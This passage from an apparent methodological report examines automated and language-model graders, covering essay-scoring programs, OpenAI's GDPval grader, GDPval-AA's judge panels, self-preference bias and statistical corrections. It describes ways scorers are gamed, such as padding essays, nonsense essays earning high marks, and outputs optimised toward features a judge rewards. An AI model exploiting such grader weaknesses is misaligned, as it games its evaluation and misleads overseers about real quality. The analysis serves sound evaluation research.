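For example, suppose two teachers' marks correlate at 0.7, and the number of words in an essay also correlates at 0.7 with each teacher's marks, because pupils who write well tend to write more in the time allowed. A program that converts word counts into marks with the same average and spread as the teachers' will have a QWK of about 0.7 with either teacher, which makes it as good as a second teacher by this measure.

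The program fails once pupils know how it works. If the standard deviation of essay length is 100 words and that of scores is one mark, a pupil can gain a mark by adding 100 words of repetition. A test on ordinary essays would not reveal this, because few of the pupils who wrote them had a reason to pad them.

Perelman and students also built Babel, a generator of grammatical nonsense, and commercial scoring programs gave some of its essays high marks. ETS had answered his earlier criticism by saying that anyone able to follow his advice for fooling e-rater was probably already a good writer. Developers also point out that length is a real sign of fluency in timed writing, and that a human often marks the essay as well in high-stakes tests.

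The first reply is weak for padding, because padding takes little skill. Human readers would catch Babel's nonsense, but sensible padding is more likely to sway them, as it did the reviewers who preferred padded peer reviews (Section 6). Developers could settle much of the dispute with a similar experiment, in which they pad a sample of essays and report how much the program's marks and human marks each rise.

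### Language models as essay markers

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) says that some recent studies report moderate to high agreement between language models and human markers when each essay gets a single overall mark. In a national examination covered by *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), the models' errors were often within the range of variation between two human graders. But that range is easier to stay within when the graders disagree. If one gives 2 and the other gives 5, any mark from 2 to 5 is within the range.

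Nearly all of the models in that study were also consistently harsher or more lenient than the graders. An examination board could correct a constant bias by adjusting every mark by the same amount. However, the two Gemini models were too harsh on 9th-grade essays but not on 12th-grade ones, so a correction based on one examination would have been wrong for the other.

In March 2026, *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* reported much weaker agreement. Marks from a LLaMA model correlated with human marks at 0.315, and those from Qwen 2.5 72B at 0.339, but these figures combine essays with mathematics and programming. The correlation was about 0.48 for programming and close to zero for mathematics, where both models gave nearly every answer almost full marks. Because the mathematics marks barely varied, they couldn't correlate strongly with human marks even if most of them were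 right.

The study's evidence of bias is more relevant to essays. The researchers varied the style of pupils' answers. In mathematics, the models accepted a correct solution whether the pupil wrote "subtract 5 from both sides" or "u gotta take away 5". In essays, Qwen consistently gave informal and non-native English lower marks than the human markers did. A penalty for informal English may be fair if the rubric covers language, but not if the mark is meant to reflect only the argument and evidence. A single correlation with human marks would not show which pupils received lower marks because of their style.

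### RAND's comparison of ways to use a rubric

Marks from a language model also depend on how researchers present the rubric. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods on several kinds of work. They applied four of them to 235 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, which two or three experts had each marked from 1 to 6:

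- **Single rubric.** The model receives the original rubric and the essay, and gives a mark.
- **Decomposition.** Another model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and software chooses how much weight each one gets.
- **Metaprompting.** A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **Prompt optimisation.** A program called DSPy searches for the wording that gives the smallest errors on practice essays.

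The fifth method, which checks a list of required items one at a time, suits technical answers better than essays. The table gives the average distance from the experts' mark as a share of the scale, so lower is better:

| Model | Single rubric | Decomposition | Metaprompting | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
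| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 0.300 |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. For essays, the main reason to prefer it is that metaprompting took more work and did only about as well with most models. Prompt optimisation more than doubled the error for three of the five models. GPT-4.1 wrote the practice essays used for optimisation, and another model checked their marks. Dev and colleagues suspect that the prompts fitted these artificial essays too closely and didn't carry over to real pupils' work.

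The study also compared GPT-4.1 with three administrative assistants, who had completed a training module and marked a sample of the essays. GPT-4.1's error was about 3 percentage points lower, at less than a thousandth of the estimated cost. The sample of assistants was small and none were teachers, so this doesn't show that the model can replace a trained examiner. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

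Average error can make a marker look better than it is. If the experts' marks followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one mark, a program that gave every essay the average mark would be wrong by about 0.8 marks, or 0.16 on this measure, almost the same as the administrative assistants' average error of 0.159. The program's QWK would be zero, because it would give good and bad essays the same mark. A report on automated marking should therefore include QWK or a correlation, along with the average error and the error of a program that gives every essay the same mark.

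A good result on one set of essays may not carry over to another. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. A university that changes the model or prompt, or relies on results from another institution, would need its own staff to mark a new sample without seeing the model's marks. At least two people should mark each script, so that the university can check whether the model disagrees with staff more than they disagree with each other.

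## OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI trained an automated grader to compare pairs of GDPval deliverables the way experts do, then checked how often it agreed with the experts. The grader is based on GPT-5-high, which is GPT-5 set to reason at length before it answers. It is faster and cheaper than experts, and OpenAI has offered it to outside researchers as a free service. But Patwardhan and colleagues call it experimental and still recommend human grading.

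### What the grader can open

The automated grader works in a closed computing environment that has no internet connection and runs only Python. Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable, for these reasons:

- **Internet access.** Some tasks can't be done offline, such as finding and downloading music.
- **Programming languages.** Three software tasks need languages other than Python.
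- **Fonts.** Some human deliverables use fonts that the grader lacks, so they look different from how they would on an ordinary computer.
- **Sound.** The grader transcribes speech poorly and struggles with sounds other than voices.

The environment may also favour AI work on the other 208 tasks. The grader has the same software packages that OpenAI's models used to make their deliverables, so the models' files probably display as intended, while a professional may have used different software. The grader could also miss faults that experts saw. According to OpenAI's formatting prompt for GPT-5 (Section 6), certain characters display badly "on some people's computers", so the black squares in GPT-5's PDFs may not have appeared in the grader's environment. Patwardhan and colleagues report no test of this.

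### "Within 5%" of human agreement

Patwardhan and colleagues ran the grader on the gradable tasks three times and measured its agreement with experts using the half-credit formula from Section 2. Average agreement was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts. They call this "within 5%" of human agreement.

The gap is 5.1 percentage points, so the phrase is accurate only after rounding. More importantly, graders with unrelated verdicts would agree about half the time. If chance agreement is 51%, Section 2's estimate for a strong AI system, the experts are about 20 points above chance and the automated grader about 15, so the grader's agreement beyond chance is a quarter lower than the experts'. If chance agreement is 59%, the estimate for a mix of weak and strong systems, it is more than two fifths lower. Both calculations assume that the grader declares wins, ties and losses as often as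 the experts do.

A grader that always chose the human deliverable, without opening any files, would agree fully with every expert who preferred the human work and get half credit for ties. The five AI systems with published rates won or tied an average of 33% of their comparisons, so this grader's average agreement with experts on them would be at least 67%. That is higher than the 65.7% for OpenAI's grader, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of deliverables. But the grader would be useless because it would give every AI system a score of zero.

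The automated grader agreed less with experts about work from capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. The lower agreement is consistent with self-preference but doesn't prove it, because an agreement score doesn't show which deliverable the grader favoured when it disagreed with experts. Publishing each system's score from the automated grader next to its score from experts would show whether the grader favoured OpenAI models more than experts did.

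### The UK AI Security Institute's replication

The UK AI Security Institute's replication notes allow a rough comparison between the automated grader's scores and OpenAI's official leaderboard. The Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort on GDPval and sent the deliverables to OpenAI's grading service. The service graded each one three times, and GPT-5 averaged 47.3%, plus or minus 6.2 points. The leaderboard figures were 31.9% for wins and 34.6% for wins and ties, or about 33% with each tie counted as half a win.

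The 14-point gap is more than twice the margin of error. The automated score is also higher than the 38.8% rate of wins and ties that OpenAI published for GPT-5 (Section 4), even though Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better with more reasoning effort.

The Institute gave GPT-5 different tools than OpenAI did, so GPT-5's deliverables may have been better. The service also graded 219 of the 220 tasks, which must include at least 11 of the 12 that OpenAI considers ungradable. But even if GPT-5 had won on all of those, removing them would lower its score only to about 44%. The grader may also rate GPT-5's work too highly. The Institute has published the deliverables, so experts could test this by grading them.

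It is unclear whether the service still runs or which model it uses now. As of June 2026, the Institute still directed users to it and described the grader as GPT-5 with various tools. If OpenAI has changed the model since then, the 65.7% figure may no longer apply.

### Two judges with equal agreement and different win rates

Suppose experts compare an AI system's work with a professional's in 100 cases and prefer the AI deliverable in 40. Two judge models each agree with the experts in 80 cases:

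| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins that the judge calls losses | 10 | 0 |
| AI losses that the judge calls wins | 10 | 20 |
| Agreement with experts | 80% | 80% |
| AI system's win rate | 40% | 60% |

Judge A's errors cancel out. Judge B's all favour the AI system, so a system that usually loses appears to win most of the time. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a formula for this bias:

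bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

Here b is the true win rate, p is the share of true wins that the judge labels correctly, and q is the share of true losses that it labels correctly. For Judge B, b is 0.4, p is 1 and q is 40/60, so the bias is (1 − 40/60) × 0.6, or 20 percentage points.

Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader with agreement r can misstate a system's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. The grader that always prefers human work reaches this limit, because its agreement is 67% and its scores are 33 points too low. For OpenAI's grader, the limit is 34 points. Its actual bias is probably much smaller, but the agreement figure alone doesn't rule out a bias that large.

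The risk is greater in a ranking, because a judge can overrate one system and underrate another. If a judge agrees with experts at rate r on every system, it is guaranteed to order two systems correctly only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 40 points at 80% agreement. Dorner and colleagues note that leading models often differ by only a few points, so agreement would have to exceed 99% to guarantee their order by itself.

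A judge can even reverse the ranking of two systems that are both better than it is. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, and 10 of those answers are wrong. Two newer systems answer the same 90 questions correctly as the judge. Of the remaining 10, the first system gets 4 right and the second gets 8. Their true scores are 94 and 98, but the judge gives them 96 and 92 because it marks down every correct answer that differs from its own. In a partly artificial test, Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to mark Claude Sonnet and versions of it that they had improved by correcting some of its mistakes. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions, but its marks badly distorted the ranking.

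A judge can also be wrong about one comparison in a study even if it is right about most of them. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, used a judge model to score AI-generated images from 0 to 2. It scored images based on a short, correct description 0.24 points higher than images based on the generator's own longer plan. Two human annotators checked 40 of the prompts and found a gap of only 0.03, although they confirmed the study's central findings. Xu and colleagues therefore claim only that the short description does as well as the plan.

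### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

A judge model could agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other. When two experts disagree, either of them may have made the mistake, but a judge that made no mistakes would disagree with an expert only when the expert was wrong.

Leaving ties aside, agreement of 70.8% between experts implies that each errs about 18% of the time, if errors are independent and all pairs are equally hard (Section 3). A judge would then agree with a single expert at these rates:

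| Judge's error rate | Agreement with one expert |
|---|---|
| 0% | 82% |
| 8% (like a majority of three experts) | 77% |
| 18% (like one expert) | 71% |
| 26% | 66% |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 50% |

OpenAI's grader is close to the fourth row, so a 5-point gap in agreement corresponds to a gap of about 8 points in error rate. If some pairs are harder than others, the highest possible agreement with experts is lower than 82%. In the extreme case, where experts are always right on some pairs and guess on the rest, a perfect judge would match them 71% of the time.

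A judge can also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other when their tastes differ. If 70% of lawyers prefer the shorter of two memos, two randomly chosen lawyers agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A judge that always picks the shorter memo agrees with a randomly chosen lawyer 70% of the time. This shows only that the judge predicts the majority preference, which may be wrong (Section 1).

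### ReFigBench's 72.4% and 59.1%

ReFigBench, the September 2026 benchmark of rebuilt scientific figures discussed in Section 4, seems to be a real case, because its judge model agreed with people more often (72.4%) than people agreed with each other (59.1%). Fan and colleagues had the judge, GPT-5.4, score each slide out of 100 and treated the higher score as its preference. They then compared these preferences with 2,990 human verdicts that named a winner.

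The 59.1% agreement rate between human graders may include ties (Section 4). It comes from only 154 pairs graded by more than one person, so the true rate could be between about 51% and 67%. If human graders agreed only 59.1% of the time and judged independently, no judge could match individual graders on more than about 71% of the same pairs. The reported 72.4% is slightly above that limit, which suggests that the two figures come from different mixes of pairs or that the small sample is misleading.

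The results on how agreement varies with the judge's score gap are more useful:

| Difference between the judge's two scores | Agreement with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 points | 47% |
| 2 to 5 points | 58% |
| 5 to 10 points | 70% |
| 10 points or more | 87% |

A benchmark could use the judge for pairs with large gaps and send the rest to people. Averaging the judge's scores over three runs removed some of its random error, which raised its overall agreement from 72.4% to 75.1%.

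The judge also applied different standards from the human graders. Its average scores for the ten agent set-ups correlated at 0.958 with the human ratings. But for two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and MiMo-v2.5, the judge scored slides made without a specialised toolkit higher, while people preferred those made with it. Slides made with the toolkit nearly always lacked connectors, the lines that stay attached to a box when someone moves it. The judge's rubric penalised this heavily, while people seemed to care more about how the slides looked.

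### Testing whether a judge can replace a grader

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose testing whether a judge model represents a group of graders as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three graders and usually 50 to 100 items. Suppose three lawyers and a judge model each compare the same 100 pairs of memos:

1. Set one lawyer aside and use the other two as the standard.
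2. For each pair, count how many of these two agree with the judge and how many agree with the lawyer who was set aside. Suppose the counts are equal on 76 pairs, higher for the lawyer on 16 and higher for the judge on 8.
3. Credit equal counts to both. The judge is at least as good as the lawyer on 84% of pairs, and the lawyer is at least as good as the judge on 92%.
4. Subtract an allowance for the cost of human grading from the lawyer's figure. Calderon and colleagues use 20 points for experts, which leaves 72%.
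5. Check whether the judge's 84% is significantly higher than 72%. The difference of 12 points is about 2.5 times its standard error of 4.9 points, so the judge beats this lawyer.
6. Repeat the comparison for the other two lawyers, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the lawyers, which here means two of the three.

In this example, the judge beats the lawyer even though the lawyer was the better match on twice as many pairs. The judge would not beat the lawyer with the 10-point allowance that Calderon and colleagues use for crowd workers. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough for its price. The test also ignores the direction of errors, so the judge could pass even if it wrongly preferred an AI system's memo on all 16 pairs where the lawyer did better.

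Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench. The MT-Bench task is the most like GDPval's, because experts compare pairs of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict in 68% of these comparisons, slightly more than the 66% agreement between two experts, but on the full dataset it didn't beat any of the experts in the test. Disagreement among the experts may partly explain this, since Calderon and colleagues warn that a model is less likely to pass when graders disagree a lot.

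Different experts grade each of GDPval's 44 occupations, so no group has graded all the tasks. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to such data. It repeatedly draws several human verdicts for each item, replaces one with the judge model's, and tests whether agreement falls. About 100 items are often enough, and judge models passed in about half of the set-ups with real data.

### Correcting a judge's win rate

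A judge that passes such a test can still produce an inaccurate win rate. Fiedler points out that correcting a win rate requires human verdicts on some of the work the judge has graded.

One method is the general version of the Rogan-Gladen estimator from Section 3, which uses those verdicts to estimate p, the judge's sensitivity, and q, its specificity:

true win rate = (judge's win rate − (1 − q)) / (p + q − 1)

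For Judge B, this gives (0.60 − 0.33) / 0.67, or 40%, which is the correct win rate. But p and q can differ between AI systems (Section 3), so values estimated from GPT-4o's work may give the wrong correction for GPT-5's. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in the estimation and lets them vary between groups of outputs.

Prediction-powered inference instead measures the bias directly. Experts and the judge both grade a small random sample, the judge grades many more comparisons alone, and researchers combine the results:

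estimate = judge's average on the large set + (experts' average − judge's average) on the small sample

Suppose Judge B grades 2,000 further comparisons and gives the AI system a win rate of 61%. Judge B overestimated the win rate by 20 points on the 100 comparisons in the table above, so the corrected estimate is 41%. Its margin of error is about 8 points, compared with almost 10 points for the 100 expert verdicts alone.

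The improvement is small because the correction itself depends on only 100 expert verdicts. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best weighting of the two sources, each expert verdict becomes worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

expert verdicts, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. For Judge B, ρ is 0.67 and the factor is 1.8.

Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, even the best correction reduces the number of human verdicts needed by at most half. In their experiments on exam questions and MT-Bench, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This limits the method most for new AI systems, which may be better than any available judge.

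OpenAI's grader would probably save far less than half. If we ignore ties and assume that the grader and the experts both give an AI system a 40% win rate, agreement of 65.7% implies a correlation of about 0.29. Even with unlimited automated verdicts, 100 expert verdicts would then be only as informative as about 109 expert verdicts alone. Much of the problem is that single expert verdicts are noisy. If the unlimited extra verdicts came instead from a second expert who agreed with the first 70.8% of the time, the equivalent number would rise only to about 118.

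## Judge models that rank professional work without human graders

OpenAI was able to compare its automated grader with expert verdicts on the same deliverables. Most leaderboards have no expert verdicts on new AI systems, because experts are too slow and expensive to grade every release. GDPval-AA, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives GDPval's 220 public tasks to new AI systems and uses only judge models to grade the work.

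### How GDPval-AA grades

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a procedure in which an AI system works on a task in a closed computing environment, with web access and up to 250 turns, and submits its files. Software then pairs the submission with another system's work on the same task and randomly labels the two A and B. A judge model receives the task, the reference files and both submissions, with documents converted to text and images. It then selects the submission that responds better to the task.

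The early comparisons spread each system across tasks, judges and opponents. Later comparisons mostly pair systems with similar ratings. With this pairing, the effects of early luck can persist (Section 10), though the balanced start reduces that risk.

The company has changed both the judges and the scale since it added GDPval-AA to its Intelligence Index, a combined score for AI models, in January 2026:

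| Version | Judges | Fixed point of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | No human baseline |
| v2 (June 2026) | A panel of three models | Human experts' work at 1000 |
| v2.1 (September 2026) | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 |

In October 2026, the company dropped GDPval-AA from the index, but it still publishes the leaderboard.

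For each comparison, the software draws one of the panel's three judges instead of having all three vote, so a single model's mistake still decides the result. Comparisons with audio or video files always go to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Artificial Analysis's methodology gives no figure for how often GDPval-AA's judges agree with human experts. The company does report checking models against human judgment elsewhere, for example to choose the one that marks answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. But deciding whether an answer matches a key is much easier than deciding which of two financial models is better. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a secondary account, says that Artificial Analysis tested its first judge for self-preference, but the methodology reports no such result for GDPval-AA.

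### When human work stood at 1000

In v2, a rating above 1000 meant that the judges would be expected to prefer a system's work to the human experts' work more often than not. Section 1's Elo formula turns the ratings into expected win rates. The ratings below are the ones that systems-analysis.ru gives for the launch of v2:

| AI system | Rating | Expected win rate against human work |
|---|---|---|
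| Claude Fable 5 | 1818 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1638 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1531 | 96% |

These win rates count ties as half a win, and they are much higher than OpenAI's own results. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons (Section 4). If none of those were ties, GPT-5.5 would have a lead of 300 points and a score of 1300 instead of 1531. Any ties would lower its score further.

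The judges may be too generous to AI work, but there are other possible explanations. The two companies gave GPT-5.5 different tools, so its deliverables weren't the same. The Elo model may also have exaggerated the lead. If the software mostly paired systems with similar ratings, as it does now, few comparisons would have been directly between GPT-5.5 and human work. Its lead would then depend on a chain of predictions through intermediate systems (Section 1), which may not hold. Having experts grade a few hundred pairs of GPT-5.5 and human deliverables from GDPval-AA would test both the judges and those predictions.

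### What disappears with the human anchor

The company can choose any fixed point, because only differences between ratings matter (Section 1). On the v2.1 scale, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first in late November 2026, with a rating of 1866. That is 266 points above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fixed rating, which corresponds to an 82% win rate against that model. The rating doesn't measure how Claude's work compares with a professional's. Readers can't convert it to the old scale by subtracting 600, because that would assume that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is exactly 600 points better than human work.

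The new scale also has no point that marks parity with professionals. If every system on the leaderboard improved by 100 points relative to professionals, the ratings would stay the same because the differences between systems would not change.

Comparing AI work with human work can also expose faults that all the AI systems share. If every system left the August 2027 deadline out of Anna's tax memo (Section 7), no comparison between two AI memos would reveal the omission. The methodology now describes only comparisons between two models' submissions.

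The company doesn't explain the change, but there is a reasonable technical case for it. A comparison that one side wins 99% of the time provides about 0.01 units of information by Section 10's formula, compared with 0.25 for an even match. Human work had therefore become a poor reference point for measuring the strongest systems. Keeping the human deliverables in the pool with their own rating would have avoided this problem and preserved the comparison with human work.

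The level of the human anchor depends on how the experts worked, so "human expert performance" is not a fixed standard. *Joules-to-GDP* compared the AI system GLM 5.2 with two sets of human deliverables for the GDPval tasks, one by experts working alone and one by experts using Claude. A judge model rated GLM 5.2's work as good as or better than the experts' about half as often when the experts had used Claude. Experts using AI may have done better work, or the judge may have favored the AI-written parts. The study can't separate these explanations because it doesn't report how human experts would have compared the two sets.

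### Estimating a judge's quality from other judges

Version 2.1 also changed how the company calculates ratings. It now uses Crowd-BT, a variant of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. In its standard form, a judge of quality η prefers i to j with probability

η × P(i beats j) + (1 − η) × P(j beats i)

This is Section 3's formula for grader error, with 1 − η as the error rate. Grader errors pull win rates toward 50%, and correcting for them spreads the ratings out. An observed win rate of 64% corresponds to a gap of 100 points if the judge never errs. If η is 0.9, the corrected win rate is (0.64 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 67.5%, and the gap is 127 points.

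Artificial Analysis estimates a judge's quality, η, from past GDPval-AA judgments, which all came from judge models. A judge therefore counts as accurate if its verdicts fit the ranking that best explains all the judges' verdicts. If all the judges overrate long reports, that bias will raise the reports' estimated quality. Estimating η from expert verdicts would avoid this problem.

### What other benchmarks have checked

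*Joules-to-GDP* is unusual in publishing a check of its judge's pairwise verdicts on GDPval work against human experts. The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was given the AI deliverable, the human one and the task's rubric. In a blinded review of 32 randomly chosen comparisons, experts agreed with the judge in 23 (72%) on whether GLM 5.2's work was at least as good as the human's.

*Joules-to-GDP* found that the judge agreed with experts in 72% of comparisons, but there were only 32, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. The study's results by occupation imply that the judge gave GLM 5.2 a win or tie about 58% of the time. If experts did so equally often, they and the judge would agree 51% of the time by chance, just below that range. The paper compares its 72% with 65% agreement between people, but the 65% comes from another study, which used different material, so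 it doesn't show that the judge agreed with experts more often than a second expert would have.

Three judge models also graded the same GLM 5.2 deliverables:

| Judges compared | Same verdict (win, tie or loss) | Same on loss or no loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.2% | 79.2% |
| Gemini and GPT-5 mini | 74.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 72.3% | 72.8% |

When GLM 5.2 did each task twice and Gemini judged both attempts, the two results matched on 77.7% of tasks. Changing the judge therefore changed the result about as often as having GLM 5.2 redo the task.

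Most other designs use rubrics. In PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions from the data company Scale AI, the judge agreed with experts on 80.2% of individual criteria, and experts agreed with one another on 79.6%. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Artificial Analysis runs it with GPT-4.1 as the judge and adjusts the scores for length.

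Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, the legal benchmark from Section 6, goes furthest in separating fatal errors from ordinary weaknesses. It has 120 private tasks, each with 44 to 90 criteria. Three judge models mark every criterion, and the main score is the share of judges who find that a deliverable meets all of them. A separate check looks for hallucinations in two steps:

1. One judge lists statements that seem false and quotes the evidence.
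2. A second, sceptical judge compares each statement with the source documents, then upholds or dismisses the objection and decides whether the error is material.

Any material hallucination then triggers the zero-credit rule from Section 6. The second step guards against false accusations, but it can't catch an error that the first judge missed. The check also covers only the facts of the case, not citations to case law and statutes. A memo with an invented court judgment can therefore pass, even though one with an invented clause in the client's contract gets no credit.

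Harvey's studies of human preferences found that hallucinations were a main reason experts preferred one of two otherwise comprehensive answers. This finding gives the zero-credit rule some support, but it doesn't measure how reliably the judges apply the rule. GPT-6 Sol was effective at finding material hallucinations, according to the methodology, which doesn't give the share it found.

### Agreement on criteria and agreement on pairs

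PRBench's 80.2% and the 65.7% for OpenAI's GDPval grader are not directly comparable because they measure different tasks. A judge marking a rubric criterion might have to decide whether a memo gives the last date on which Anna qualifies for the exclusion. In a pairwise comparison, the judge has to find the relevant differences and weigh, say, a missing date against a clearer explanation, work that a rubric's writer does in advance.

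Chance agreement differs too. If the judge and the experts each pass 70% of criteria, unrelated verdicts would match 58% of the time, and raw agreement of 80% would correspond to a kappa of 0.52. If they each pass 80%, unrelated verdicts would match 68% of the time, and the same raw agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.38.

Even a known error rate on criteria doesn't determine the error rate on pairs. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally important criteria, and a judge marks each one correctly 90% of the time. The judge scores two deliverables and prefers the one with more points, with equal scores split evenly. If its errors are independent, it will pick the right winner about this often:

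| True difference in criteria met | Right winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 6 | 99% |

The same judge's accuracy on pairs could therefore be mediocre or almost perfect, depending on how close the deliverables are in quality. Even a judge that always picks the right winner by the rubric could disagree with experts if the rubric rewards the wrong things, as JudgmentBench's rubrics may have done.

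Small error rates on individual criteria matter much more when a deliverable must meet every criterion to pass. The median LAB-AA rubric has 55 criteria. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a deliverable meets, a perfect deliverable has a 58% chance of passing (0.99⁵⁵). If the judge wrongly fails 2%, the chance is 33%. The headline score can therefore be far too low even when agreement on individual criteria is 98%. Artificial Analysis also reports how many deliverables miss only one or two criteria, which gives readers some idea of how much these errors could affect the score.

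### Separating self-preference from leniency

A judge that gives its own company's model high marks may be lenient with every model rather than biased toward its own. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) separated leniency from favoritism. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four AI models reply to each. A safe reply would acknowledge the missing information or ask for it. The same four models then judged all 200 replies.

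GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved an average of 70% of them. The raw gap is 16 percentage points, but GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of other models' replies. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts this general leniency:

| | GPT-5.5's replies | The other three models' replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 86% | 83% |
| Average of the other three judges | 70% | 78% |
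| Difference | 16 points | 5 points |

The adjusted gap is 16 − 5, or 11 points. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 4 for Grok 4.3 and −2 for Claude Opus 4.8. The adjustment is useful because it accounts for how strict a judge is overall. Grok approved its own replies less often than the other judges did, but it was even stricter with other models' replies.

The calculation assumes that, without self-preference, GPT-5.5 would be more lenient than the other judges by the same amount for every model's replies. Self-preference may have raised the 78% in the table, because that figure includes the other judges' verdicts on their own replies. Excluding those verdicts reduces GPT-5.5's adjusted gap only from 11 points to 10.

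The evidence that self-preference exists across the four models is modest. Afrasyab tried all 24 ways of pairing each model with one judge as its supposed relative. The real pairing produced the strongest association, which would happen by chance one time in 24 (a probability of 0.04). The estimate for GPT-5.5 alone was too uncertain to rule out zero. He added this analysis after the original study had been planned. Since each company supplied only one model, the results can't show whether a judge favours its company's models, its own replies in particular, or any reply in a familiar style.

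The choice of judge still made a practical difference. As the only judge, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as unsafely confident, the second-best result. With the other three judges, the figure was 30%, close to the worst. Afrasyab also cites a study by Pombal and colleagues, who found that self-preference persists even when judges apply objective rubric criteria, and that it can shift HealthBench-style scores by several points.

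A panel dilutes self-preference but doesn't necessarily make a ranking fair. GDPval-AA's judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If each judge raised its own company's win rate by 12 points, a Claude model would win 54% of comparisons against an equally good model from Kimi, a Chinese developer with no judge on the panel, because the Claude judge decides a third of them. That is a lead of about 28 Elo points. In November, the top three systems, from Anthropic, Meta and Kimi, were within 10 points of one another, each with a margin of error of about 26. For the Harvey benchmark, Artificial Analysis says it checked its panel for self-preference and found minimal bias, but the methodology includes no figures. A table like the one above for each judge would show how much self-preference remains.

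### When the judges agree and the clinicians don't

Afrasyab also gave 50 of the replies to two independent clinicians, who didn't know which model had written them or what the judges had decided. As a physician, he rated the same replies himself, but he treated the independent clinicians' ratings as the main standard.

| Rater | Replies approved |
|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
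| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

The judges' agreement with one another across the full set of replies was 0.65, measured by a multi-rater kappa, but their individual kappas with the majority verdict of the three physicians were only 0.20 to 0.43. A benchmark that published only the judges' agreement with one another would have made them look more reliable than they were.

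All four judges approved 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of these and the more lenient one about a sixth. Agreement with the stricter clinician was higher when approval required all four judges (kappa 0.56) than when it required at least two (0.30), but Grok alone did about as well (0.55). The sample is too small to show which rule is best, but pooling the judges didn't guarantee better verdicts.

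The clinicians agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.47), so they are not a perfect standard either. Some of the shortened messages were also poor tests, because by Afrasyab's count, 14 of the 33 different messages behind these replies could still be answered without the missing half. But the gap between the judges and the physicians was wider on the clinical questions that did lack information.

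Judge models can agree for reasons unrelated to quality. Their developers train them on much of the same text and reward similar kinds of answers, so they may share a bias toward complete, confident prose. They also receive the same converted files, so if the conversion drops a hidden sheet from a workbook, every judge will miss any error on that sheet. In Section 8, AI raters of peer reviews agreed with one another more than with scientists.

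Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because at least one judge must be wrong if the pair has a true winner. Experts could grade those pairs, but they should also grade a random sample of the pairs on which all the judges agree. Otherwise, mistakes shared by all the judges would go undetected.

### When a judge becomes the target

A judge's agreement with experts can fall once developers start to optimise for its scores. Suppose an AI system writes four versions of every report and a judge picks the one it scores highest. The versions differ in real quality and in features that raise only the judge's score, such as confident headings. If the two vary equally and independently, and the judge gives them equal weight, the chosen reports will average 0.73 standard deviations above the mean on both, so only half of the gain in the judge's score comes from better quality.

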